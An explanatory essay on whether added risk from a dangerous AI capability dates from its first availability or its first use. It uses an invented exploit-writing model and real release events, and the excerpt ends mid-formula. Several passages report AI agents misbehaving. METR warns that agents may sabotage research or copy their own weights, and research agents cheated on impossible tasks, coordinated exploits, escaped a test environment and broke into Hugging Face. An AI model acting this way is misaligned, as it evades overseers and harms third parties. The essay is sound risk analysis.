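# When a dangerous AI capability starts to add risk: first availability or first use

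## The steps from a trained model to harm

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. Examples include breaking into computer systems and helping someone make a biological weapon. Months can pass between a model gaining such a capability and someone doing harm with it, and more people usually gain access to the model in that time. The onset of the added risk is the date from which the capability is counted as adding danger, and several dates could qualify for a single model.

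Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, and its testers find that the model can write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in someone's software to break in. In March the company releases the model to the public. In October a criminal group becomes the first to use it in an attack. When did the risk begin?

### Risk, harm and capability

Harm has already happened, as when a gang breaks into a hospital's network and the hospital loses its records, while risk concerns harm that may still come. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), define it in nearly the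 same way. People usually multiply the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would cost $1 billion is an expected loss of $1 million. That estimate can be right even if nothing goes wrong that year, and a single attack doesn't prove that it was too low. An investigator may be able to find the date of a break-in in a server log, but no log records when a risk began, so people have to argue for one date or another.

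Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". For example, a model that writes a poor exploit in reply to one typed question may write a good one if it can run its code, see the error and try again. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing power. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to push performance as high as they can in their tests, and to allow for the difference if an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did. January is therefore a slightly approximate date in the example, because it is when the testers found the capability. The model may have had it in December, and with less thorough testing the company might not have learned of it until the summer.

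Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only other tools, such as the internet. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose, and a low marginal risk can be a reason to release the model. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. Exposure is how many people could use a dangerous capability, and for how long, whether or not anyone did.

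### From development to impact

The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that misuse risk depends on more than the model. Harm often requires a series of tasks, and the model may help with only some of them. The rest can depend on equipment, a way of reaching victims, or how well the victims have prepared.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a causal chain with five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person or firm. A developer builds a general-purpose model (development). The model becomes available to various users (diffusion, which here refers only to availability, not to how many people use the model). A criminal uses it to automate the writing of spear-phishing messages (use). One of the messages works, and the criminal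 gets into a company's sensitive files (initial harm). If the company makes arms, the criminal might sell the files to a state that copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people may die as a result (impact).

Bernardi and colleagues built the chain to identify where society can intervene. A developer can decline to build a system or can limit who gets it. Once the system is available, companies can still make their employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to spot phishing, or plant false documents among the real ones. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that the chain is a simplification, because any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which can be mapped onto the five in several equally valid ways. They also note that "use" need not involve a user, and that "operation" would be the better word in some cases where people lose control of an AI system.

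Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, use a shorter chain that begins when malicious actors gain access to a capability, continues with misuse that causes harm, and ends with consequences for the offenders and remedies for the victims. This is a reasonable way to sort policies, but using it to date risk rules out January in the example before any argument about it, because no malicious actor had access then. The chain of Bernardi and colleagues includes all three candidate dates, with January as development, March as diffusion and October as use.

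### Available to whom

First availability is the first date on which a given group of people, or the model itself when run as an agent, could use the capability. The date is defined only once the group is named. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can use to systems whose every component can be downloaded. Four stages of diffusion are enough for dating risk: internal deployment, access for chosen partners, general release through a hosted service, and downloadable weights. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and its successors went through the first three stages in 2026, so there are real dates to examine.

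Internal deployment is use of a model inside the company that built it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic also used a version with no safeguards in some of its evaluations.

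Partner access began on April 7, when Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software but withheld it from general release. The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic started with nearly 50 partners and in June invited about 150 more, including power and water utilities, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. First availability therefore came about two months later for a water company in the second group than for Microsoft.

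In a hosted service, the model runs on the developer's servers and the public sends it requests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model for general use, on June 9, less than three months after it had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The public version had guardrails against use in risky areas such as cybersecurity (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, 2026). A model and its dangerous capability can therefore be released on different days. As long as the guardrails work, the public has the model without the dangerous capability. If someone finds a way around them, that day is another date of first availability, at least for that person.

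Hosted access can also stop and later resume, which interrupts exposure to the model. According to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company suspended access to both models on June 12. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* reports that the suspension followed a US export control directive. Anthropic announced in a later notice that both models were available again.

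An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Exposure to such a model has a start date, but nobody can set an end date. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists what sets these models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model on one's own machines, and the developer's inability to take access back or monitor use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how people fine-tune a released model, strip out its safeguards, compress it, merge it with others or build it into an agent, then upload the result for others to alter again.

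Theft or a leak can bypass the stages at any point. In 2022 Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in steps, with hosted access first and the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, as Solaiman recounts. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama model was online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its partner programme, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) explained that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was from leaked knowledge of the company's habits. By both accounts the group went on using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute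 would class this as unauthorised access, an intrusion by people who had not been granted entry. It distinguishes this from unauthorised use, in which a legitimate user uses the model for a forbidden purpose, for instance with deceptive prompts that get past its safeguards.

### Attempt, success and routine

"First use" is no more precise than "first availability". Practical use means using a capability in real operations, beyond tests and demonstrations. This includes defense, so a partner that repairs its own software with the model's help has put the capability to practical use, perhaps months before any attacker does. Even among attackers, "first use" could mean the first attempt, the first success or the start of routine use. An attempt may fail because the target has already fixed the flaw. The first success is roughly what Bernardi and colleagues call initial harm, which they describe,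 in cases of misuse, as success in the first part of the actor's plan. Routine use has no clear first day, so someone has to choose a threshold, such as the number of groups using the capability or the share of attacks that involve it.

Observed misuse is harmful use that somebody has detected and reported. The report may come long after the use, and some harmful use may go undetected or unreported.

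In this example, the safeguards on the invented model's hosted service are weak enough for a determined user to get exploits out of it from the first day, and nobody steals the weights.

| Step | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Development | January | Training ends and testers find that the model writes working exploits |
| Internal deployment | January | Staff start to use the model |
| Partner access | February | Twenty security firms get it and start fixing flaws |
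| General release, hosted | March | Anyone with an account can use it |
| Downloadable weights | None | The company keeps the weights |
| First attempt by attackers | October | A criminal group attacks a bank and fails |
| First success (initial harm) | November | The same group breaks into a hospital's network |
| Observed misuse | December | Investigators trace the break-in to the model and report it |
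| Impact | December onward | The hospital cancels operations and patients suffer |
| Routine use | The following spring | Several groups use the model as an ordinary tool |

The capability is first available to the staff in January, to the partners in February and to everyone else, including criminals, in March. Attackers first use it in October or November, or in the spring if only routine use counts. The preparation window is the time between a capability's appearance in a restricted model and its availability to attackers without safeguards (or, as here, with safeguards that don't hold). In this case it lasts two months, from January to March.

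### What the date is for

People want an onset date for at least three purposes, and the purposes call for different information.

Suppose that in June an insurer asks an analyst how much the model adds to the chance that a hospital suffers a serious break-in within the year. The analyst needs to know who has access to the model, how likely they are to attack, how much the model would help them and what they could have done with older tools. The analyst also needs the onset date, which is when to start counting the added risk.

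A company or government that wants to know when to act needs a date early enough for the action to work, and each action has its own deadline. The company can hold back the model only until March, but a warning to hospitals would still be of some use in October. Evidence about the model improves over time, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may choose measures that don't work, while waiting for firm data may leave society open to serious harm.

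Or the purpose may be to judge a past decision. The year after the attack, a court or a parliamentary committee might ask whether the company should have released the model in March. It would examine what the company knew at the time and what the company could have found out with better elicitation. It would also know about the November break-in, which the company did not know about in March.

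## The case for dating risk from first availability

In the example of the exploit-writing model, the public gets access in March and nobody attacks anyone until October. People who date the risk from first availability think the model was already adding danger in April, when no criminal had touched it. Their argument is short:

1. Risk concerns harm that may happen, whether or not it ever does.
2. Once someone able and willing to do harm can use a dangerous capability, harm may happen that would not have happened without it.
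3. So the capability adds risk from that date, even if nobody has used it yet.

The first premise follows from the definition of risk as the probability and severity of a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) also separates risk from what people know. A hiker may be unsure whether a grass snake is poisonous, but the snake has no poison, so there is no risk that it will poison her. Conversely, a viper is a risk to a hiker who mistakes it for a grass snake. In the same way, the model could endanger a hospital in April even if no one there had heard of it.

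The second premise should refer to the model's marginal risk, because criminals already had other tools. It also requires someone able and willing to use the capability, and most of the disagreement is about who that could be and how early they could get it.

### Harm before release

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, applied this reasoning to unreleased models in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticises safety policies that concentrate on tests just before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can endanger the wider public before release, and METR describes three ways this could happen. Someone may steal the model and run it. Employees may misuse it, for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model, running as an agent, may pursue goals that nobody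 intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers outside the company. METR adds that an agent could do this even during training.

METR compares AI developers to people who study dangerous pathogens or build nuclear technology and have to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. The pathogen comparison fits the third case best. A virus can infect a laboratory worker by accident, and an agent that is already running might also do damage that nobody chose. Stored weights are more like enriched uranium, which is dangerous mainly because somebody might take it.

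METR notes in a footnote that a company can end the risk from outside users by withdrawing a model, and the risk from employees by stopping internal use. But unless security is strong, thieves may take the weights for as long as the company holds them. Safety engineers reason similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would rather replace a flammable material than guard it, because an unforeseen chain of events can start a fire as long as the material is there. METR concedes in another footnote that testing before release prevents many harms, such as criminals' abuse of a hosted model, and is probably necessary.

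The evidence is weaker for theft than for the other two. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. If they are right, theft before release matters mainly because the internal model is usually more capable. They are more concerned about insiders. Staff may have versions without the usual safety filters, possibly for a long time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch.

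One objection is that a model only vetted staff can use is hardly "available" in the way a downloadable one is, and the number of people with access does make an enormous difference to the risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction. If that chance is *p* and *N* people have access, the chance that at least one of them wants to is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* were one in ten million (an invented figure), this chance would be about one in 10,000 with 1,000 employees, nearly 10% with a million users, and almost 100% with 100 million.

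Companies vet and monitor their employees, which lowers the risk, but employees also tend to be more skilled than the average user. Restricted access can still involve a lot of people. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview and that a leak was therefore nearly inevitable. The objection is a good reason to expect much less risk in January than in March, but it doesn't show that there was no risk in January.

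There is now evidence, as well as argument, for the third case, in which a model acts on its own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make one highly robust against security measures. In July 2026, agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had not intended to release.

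This break-in happened before any public release, so the risk must have begun before release too. The incident is less useful for choosing between first availability and first use, because both came before release. It does show that "willing" is too narrow a word for the second premise, since the agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test and didn't need a wish to hurt anyone.

### How far back the risk goes

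If a model can be dangerous inside the company, there is no obvious reason to date the risk from that point rather than earlier. The company couldn't have trained the model without earlier research, so perhaps the research added the risk. Some proposals for regulation do cover much earlier stages. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* objects that the first wave of AI policy concentrated on the stage just before deployment.

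In a thought experiment by Bostrom, the physicist Leo Szilard finds out in the 1930s that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom says the world's period of vulnerability "begins when" the easy method is discovered, even though only Szilard knows it at that point and he is horrified and wants to keep it secret. Bostrom expects the secret to get out anyway, through rediscovery, spies or careless colleagues.

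The argument from first availability concerns only whether anyone can do the harm now. The date of discovery makes sense for a forecast of what will eventually happen. On that day it may already be very likely that somebody will one day destroy a city, but nobody who wants to can do it yet. Forecasts of eventual harm also have no natural starting point, since a shrewd observer might have predicted the October attack before the company had bought the computers to train its model.

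Dating risk from research also has a practical problem. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) discuss when researchers should publish methods for generating or altering audio, video, images and text. They point out that research often advances so gradually that it is difficult to separate dangerous work from harmless work. Two pieces of work that each seem innocent may also be dangerous in combination, and it is then hard to say when the first one started to add risk.

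The modal account of risk, a minority view in philosophy, offers one way to stop the regress. On this account, an event is risky if it could easily happen, whatever its probability. *Three conceptions of risk* quotes Duncan Pritchard, who measures "easily" by how much the actual world would have to change for the event to occur. A great deal would have to change at the research stage, but once a criminal has a working tool, the only change needed may be a decision to use it.

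This fits first availability, but the account is contested. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) surveyed 105 people about Pritchard's example of two hidden bombs. One goes off if six particular numbers come up in a lottery. The other goes off only if three bizarre events happen, including the Queen of England spontaneously saying a sentence in Polish. Pritchard stipulates the same odds for both, about one in 14 million, but considers the lottery bomb much riskier. Respondents tended to prefer the second bomb, but most judged the risks equal.

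A simpler reply, which doesn't need the modal account, is based on who still has to act. Before first availability, the harm depends on other people as well as the attacker: researchers have to finish their work, and the company has to train the model and let someone use it. Afterwards, it depends on the attacker and on how well the victims defend themselves. In the example, the criminal group reaches that point in March, though thieves could reach it in January if the company's security is too weak to keep them out. The earlier research is still a cause of the risk and may even be the best place to intervene, but when to intervene is a separate question from when the risk starts.

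### Capabilities that nobody has misused yet

Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe the stages between a new capability and its regular misuse, using voice cloning as their example. In the first stage, awareness, a scammer has to realise that a cloned voice would be useful, and may have to convince a boss that it is worth the money. The second, which they call deployment, is turning the capability into a working tool for crime. How hard this is depends on whether the scammers can find people with the right skills and get round any built-in limits, and on whether cloned voices fit the phone scams they already run. The last stage is sustained use, which continues only if the scam makes money or the scammers think it does.

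Ovadya and Whittlestone call movement along this path an "access ratchet" because people generally can't undo an increase in access. This irreversibility may itself be a reason to choose an early date. Misuse is much harder to deal with once it has become easy and profitable than while criminals are still working out how to do it.

They use the progression to answer researchers who say that a capability is unlikely to cause harm because nobody has misused it yet. Such a capability could be at any point in the progression. Perhaps no criminal has heard of it, or a gang has nearly finished building its tool, and in both cases there are no known attacks. This is a good answer, and it supports the claim that risk can exist before use.

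But their examples also count against a very early date. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in a video, had existed for three years when they wrote, and nobody had turned it into a product that was easy to use. They thought this made harmful use "vastly less likely". Similarly, researchers could produce fairly good computer-generated faces for well over a year before websites let anybody make one instantly, with no technical skill. "Available" therefore has to mean that the people in question could get the method to work. Dating the onset from the paper that describes the method would put it far too early for most criminals.

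### Dangerous things that few people misuse

Even in that stricter sense, many dangerous things are available but cause little harm. In *Where Are All the Terrorist Attacks?*, written after a failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010, the security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out that guns are easy to buy, bombs are easy to make and crowded targets are everywhere. Yet attacks were rare. If availability alone is enough to add risk, then hardware shops add risk too, and the claim that an AI model adds risk becomes trivial.

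Security Boulevard's *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?* (2018) discusses two explanations for a similar puzzle, the absence of large cyberterrorist attacks. The commentator Rob Graham's explanation is that violent people and technical people have different motives, so most people who would want to commit such an attack couldn't. The other explanation, which the article presents as the better one, is that there aren't many terrorists.

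If attacks are rare because willing people lack skill, a model that supplies the skill removes the main obstacle, and the date those people can first use it matters a great deal. If attacks are rare because hardly anyone is willing, extra skill changes much less. The second explanation may well hold for terrorism, but it fits crime for money poorly, because plenty of people are willing to commit it.

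A defender of first availability can also accept that the hardware shop adds risk, but say the amount is too small to bother with. Regulators of health and environmental risks often do something like this. As Ebert and colleagues explain, they set a low threshold above zero, called *de minimis*, and ignore any risk below it. But small risks add up. Two hundred independent risks of one in 10,000 come to about 2% together, so the threshold can't safely be applied separately to each capability or each possible attacker.

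Severity matters too. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year of work. Terrorism would become a greater threat, but most cities would probably survive. He then imagines that the same five people, with the same effort, could make a pathogen that kills billions after being released in one place. He thinks someone would probably succeed within a few years. He notes that both Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. This is decent evidence that such motives exist, though not that such a group would succeed. The rarity of bombings in Times Square is little reassurance about a weapon that could kill billions if it were used once.

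### Availability to a plausible actor

A narrower version of the view survives these objections. The added risk starts when a capability comes within reach of a plausible actor, meaning a person, group or AI agent that has some motive for the harmful act and has, or can get, whatever else the act requires. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the second condition with a "gate" and a "ladder". The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money, equipment and other resources the actor can use to get there. AI adds rungs to the ladder. For instance, a model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply the centrifuges, so the explanation may complete the ladder for a state that has them and do almost nothing for an individual who doesn't.

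A single release can therefore mark the onset of risk from one actor but not from another. The others may catch up later because, as Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheaper and more widely available, even if it is extremely expensive at first. Defenders of first availability therefore have to replace the single onset date for each capability with a series of dates, and someone still has to estimate how much the risk rises at each.

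They also have to judge motives and means that they may not be able to observe. In April, before any attack, they have only a reasonable belief that some criminal group has the skill, money and motive to try. That belief can be wrong. If the group that attacked in October needed six months to learn how to get working exploits out of the model, and no other group was quicker, then March was too early a date for the start of the risk from criminals. An analyst in April would have had no good way to know this.

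## The case for dating risk from first practical use

Suppose the criminal group in the example needed six months to get working exploits out of the model. The public had the model all spring and summer, but nobody who wanted to attack a hospital knew how to use it for that. People who date risk from first practical use think this is the normal case. An attacker needs a motive, skill, money and a working method, and a newly released model supplies at most part of the method. On this view, a capability that nobody has made practical adds little risk, so the risk in the example begins in October.

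The view depends on three claims. The first is that making a dangerous capability practical takes time and leaves traces. The second is that small harms will occur before a large one and serve as a warning. The third is that restricting a capability as soon as people can get it sacrifices too many benefits.

### Availability and adoption

Much of the reasoning comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They write that "adoption is about software use, not availability", because people need time to change how they work even when a product is free and online. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until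 they redesigned their factories around electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to danger. They see "both benefits and risks as arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". This fits March at least as well as October. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that deploying a capability isn't the same as getting people to use it. ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for almost a year, and fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In these terms, the company in the example deployed its model in March. The guide also says that risks are "realized" at deployment, and a risk can exist long before it is realised.

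Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that their case on misuse doesn't depend on slow adoption. The writer Derek Thompson had accepted their account of AI's gradual economic effects but thought AI was quickly becoming dangerous in many areas. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that an attacker can skip "the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society prepares. Narayanan said in another 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that bottlenecks delay AI's effects, "both good and bad". Still, the best-known advocates of the "normal technology" position don't hold the simplest version of the first-use view.

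They have a better argument for dating risk from first practical use, based on phishing. An attacker collects personal details from social media, picks targets, has a model write the messages, and then uses the passwords that victims give away. When a model writes one persuasive email, it lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. The operation is harmful because of how the attacker combines the steps, and that combination exists only in the attacker's own code. Until somebody writes that code, there is arguably no dangerous capability to put a date on. This argument works well for phishing but less well for the model in the example, because a working exploit for a hospital's software is already a large part of a break-in.

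### What the attacker has to supply

The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motives, resources and constraints, and on society's defences. It notes that criminals may already have tools that suit them better, and that controls on dangerous materials may affect the risk more than the model does. It also warns that cheap early tests can suggest a danger that more realistic tests fail to confirm. These points favour waiting for better evidence than a test score before dating the risk.

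In August 2026, CSIS published Carter Musheno's essay on the attacker's "ladder". Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a barrier between an actor and a particular harm. A model can write any amount of propaganda, for instance, but can't supply an audience that trusts the sender.

Biology has a similar gap between advice and results. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of practical steps. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. More recently, researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them and found that 16 worked. They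 needed specially adapted models, DNA synthesis, extensive screening and their own expertise.

These findings are good evidence that public release is often too early a date for the risk from novices, but they don't establish that first use is the right one. A well-equipped laboratory may lack only what the model provides, in which case it could cause the harm from the day it gets access, before it has used the model. The narrower version of first availability, which counts only plausible actors, already covers this case.

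### Evidence before and after first use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a way to judge how likely people are to use an AI system for a given malicious purpose. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. The framework can only help with misuse that someone has already thought of.

Plausibility means that the system could do the harmful thing at least once. The evidence comes mainly from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers would. They don't need a complete success. For example, if a system can invent harmless new chemicals, it could plausibly invent harmful ones. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest a safety margin for abilities that further elicitation might bring out. In one study, a model did better when researchers put "Take a deep breath" before the request.

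Performance means how well, reliably, cheaply and easily the system does the job compared with other methods. Researchers measure it with standard tests, experiments and estimates of an attacker's costs. In one experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion. In another exercise, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and give instructions for making them. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it revealed little about the risk the chatbot added.

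Observed use means that people actually use the system for the purpose in question. The evidence comes from companies that monitor their users, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. It should cover who is using the system, exactly what for, and how often, since one terrorist asking one question is very different from dozens of groups asking routinely. This evidence matters because analysts often guess wrong about what attackers will do. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would let the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

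Observed use is the most direct evidence in the framework, but Goldstein and Sastry don't treat it as the start of the risk. Researchers can run the other tests before release, and the results are already evidence of how likely misuse is. Goldstein and Sastry advise policymakers not to focus on any one stage. They also see an ethical problem with learning from use, because the people a model could harm may have had no say in its release.

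### Time and traces

The evidence for slow adoption comes mostly from law-abiding organisations, and many of their reasons for delay don't apply to criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the health software company Epic that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital has to be very careful with a tool like that, but a phishing gang can make up for a tool that fails two times out of three by sending three times as many messages.

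Attackers have some technical work to do. According to SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, a language model without external tools is of little use for advanced tasks such as finding new flaws in software. It needs a "harness", which connects it to tools such as scanners and sets out how it should work. But SANS also notes that Claude Code and Codex, two widely available coding products, are harnesses. An attacker who starts with one of them can skip much of the work.

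An AI agent may need even less preparation. No criminal had spent months building a tool before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that adoption might one day outrun regulators. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for tasks with serious consequences, and they called the speed of adoption key to track. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends their framework "unless and until" past trends break, for instance if AI systems begin to improve themselves. How long attackers take to start using a new capability is an empirical question, and most of the data comes from cyberattacks.

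The claim about traces holds in some settings. A company that hosts a model can look through users' requests, although a request for a phishing email may look like a request for an ordinary one. With an open-weight model, investigators must rely on indirect evidence such as criminal forums, leaked chat logs and purchase records. Goldstein and Sastry expect many malicious uses to go undetected, and think these may differ systematically from the detected ones.

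Unseen use is therefore a practical problem for anyone who dates risk from first use. In the example, an analyst using this method would record the date of the December report, two months after the first attack. The delay could be much longer if the attacker were a spy agency that never wanted its victims to know.

### Whether a warning comes first

A more serious objection is that the first practical use may itself be the catastrophe. If the first group to build a pandemic virus with a model's help releases it, there will have been no smaller outbreaks to learn from. Schneier and Lie (2026) express a similar worry in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* about releasing models as capable as Mythos. They compare each release to stepping up to a precipice without knowing whether the drop is short or fatal.

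How much this matters depends on the kind of harm, and a simple model makes the dependence clearer. Suppose each use of a capability has a chance *q* of being a catastrophe and otherwise does limited harm. Suppose also that investigators notice each limited harm with probability *d*, and that the uses are independent. The chance that they notice at least one before the first catastrophe is then

(1 − *q*)*d* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

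If one use in 100 is catastrophic and investigators notice one limited harm in ten, the chance that they notice one before the first catastrophe is about 91%. If half of all uses are catastrophic, the chance falls to 9%. These figures are invented, but the first case is more like bank fraud and the second more like the deliberate release of a dangerous virus. Even 91% is too optimistic if the warning comes only a day before the catastrophe, because that may leave too little time to respond.

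A warning also helps only if people act on it. According to a timeline Musheno cites, OpenAI had a warning weeks before the Hugging Face incident. Models in training had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI found out when this caused an outage. It patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in. A small harm came before the larger one, as the first-use view predicts, but OpenAI's response to it didn't prevent the larger one.

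### The cost of acting on availability

The US order that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals. Schneier explains in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Anthropic couldn't tell them from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. The government had some reason for concern, since people got past the model's guardrails within days of its release. But the order also took the model away from everyone who used it for ordinary purposes.

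Limits on access shut out some defenders. In a US government contest, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits on access would deprive defenders of such help, while determined attackers would train their own models. They also think the limits would make more of the world's software depend on a few models, so one flaw could affect all of it.

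They also object to early restrictions on the grounds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They consider estimates of AI risk a poor basis for such limits because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. A real attack gives analysts a case to count and gives the government a reason that is much harder to dismiss. This is probably the best argument for giving first use a special place in policy.

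This argument is weaker for dating when the risk began, since a risk doesn't depend on what people know about it. An analyst learns from the October attack that criminals can use the model, but the group could probably have used it in September too.

Also, not every early response is as disruptive as restricting access. The company could have warned hospitals in March without taking the model away from anyone.

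### Defences that don't need an onset date

Defenders of the first-use view can reply that society doesn't need to date the risk early to prepare for it. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attacker has to act on the world. For example, email filters and safer browsers help defend against phishing, and checks on people who buy materials or order DNA help defend against biological weapons. Such defences also work against attackers who don't use AI, so they are worth having no matter when the added risk starts.

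This is a good reply to someone who thinks the only choices are an early ban and doing nothing. But it also implies that risk can rise before first use. Narayanan and Kapoor list the release of an open-weight model and the theft of a model's weights among the "shocks" that society should be ready for, and they note that a shock may or may not lead to harm. If a release added no risk until somebody misused the model, there would be little reason to count it as a shock.

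Defences may also not be ready in time. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected part of managing AI risk. The US health department published a framework for screening DNA orders in 2023. According to CSIS, an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. Governments would have even less reason to finish such work quickly if they assumed that a capability added no risk before the first attack.

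The first-use view depends on a danger being slow to start and doing small harms before large ones, and many dangers meet only one of these conditions. Biological weapons take a long time to make practical, but the first success could kill a great many people. Cyberattacks usually do limited damage, so there are likely to be warnings, but attackers may need very little time to start. The view fits propaganda best, because a propagandist with a new model still has to build an audience, which takes time and is hard to do in secret, and a single campaign rarely does irreparable damage. It also fits many kinds of fraud reasonably well. Criminals may adopt a new tool quickly, but the losses mostly come one victim at a time, and banks can change their checks as they learn.

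## Risk as a rate, and the last chance to prevent harm

Perhaps neither first availability nor first use works for every danger because both views assume that added risk starts at a single moment. Insurers and safety engineers often treat risk as a rate, such as expected harm per month, which may rise slowly, jump or fall. In the example of the exploit-writing model, March and October would then be two points on a curve, and neither would be when the risk began. Other writers care less about when a danger starts than about when it becomes too late to prevent the harm.

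### Adding up the risk month by month

The expected harm in any month is the product of four numbers: how many actors have access to the capability, how many attempts each of them makes on average, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from a success. Adding up the months until some time *T* gives

expected harm up to *T* = ∫ *A*(*t*) × *u*(*t*) × *s*(*t*) × *L* d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T*,

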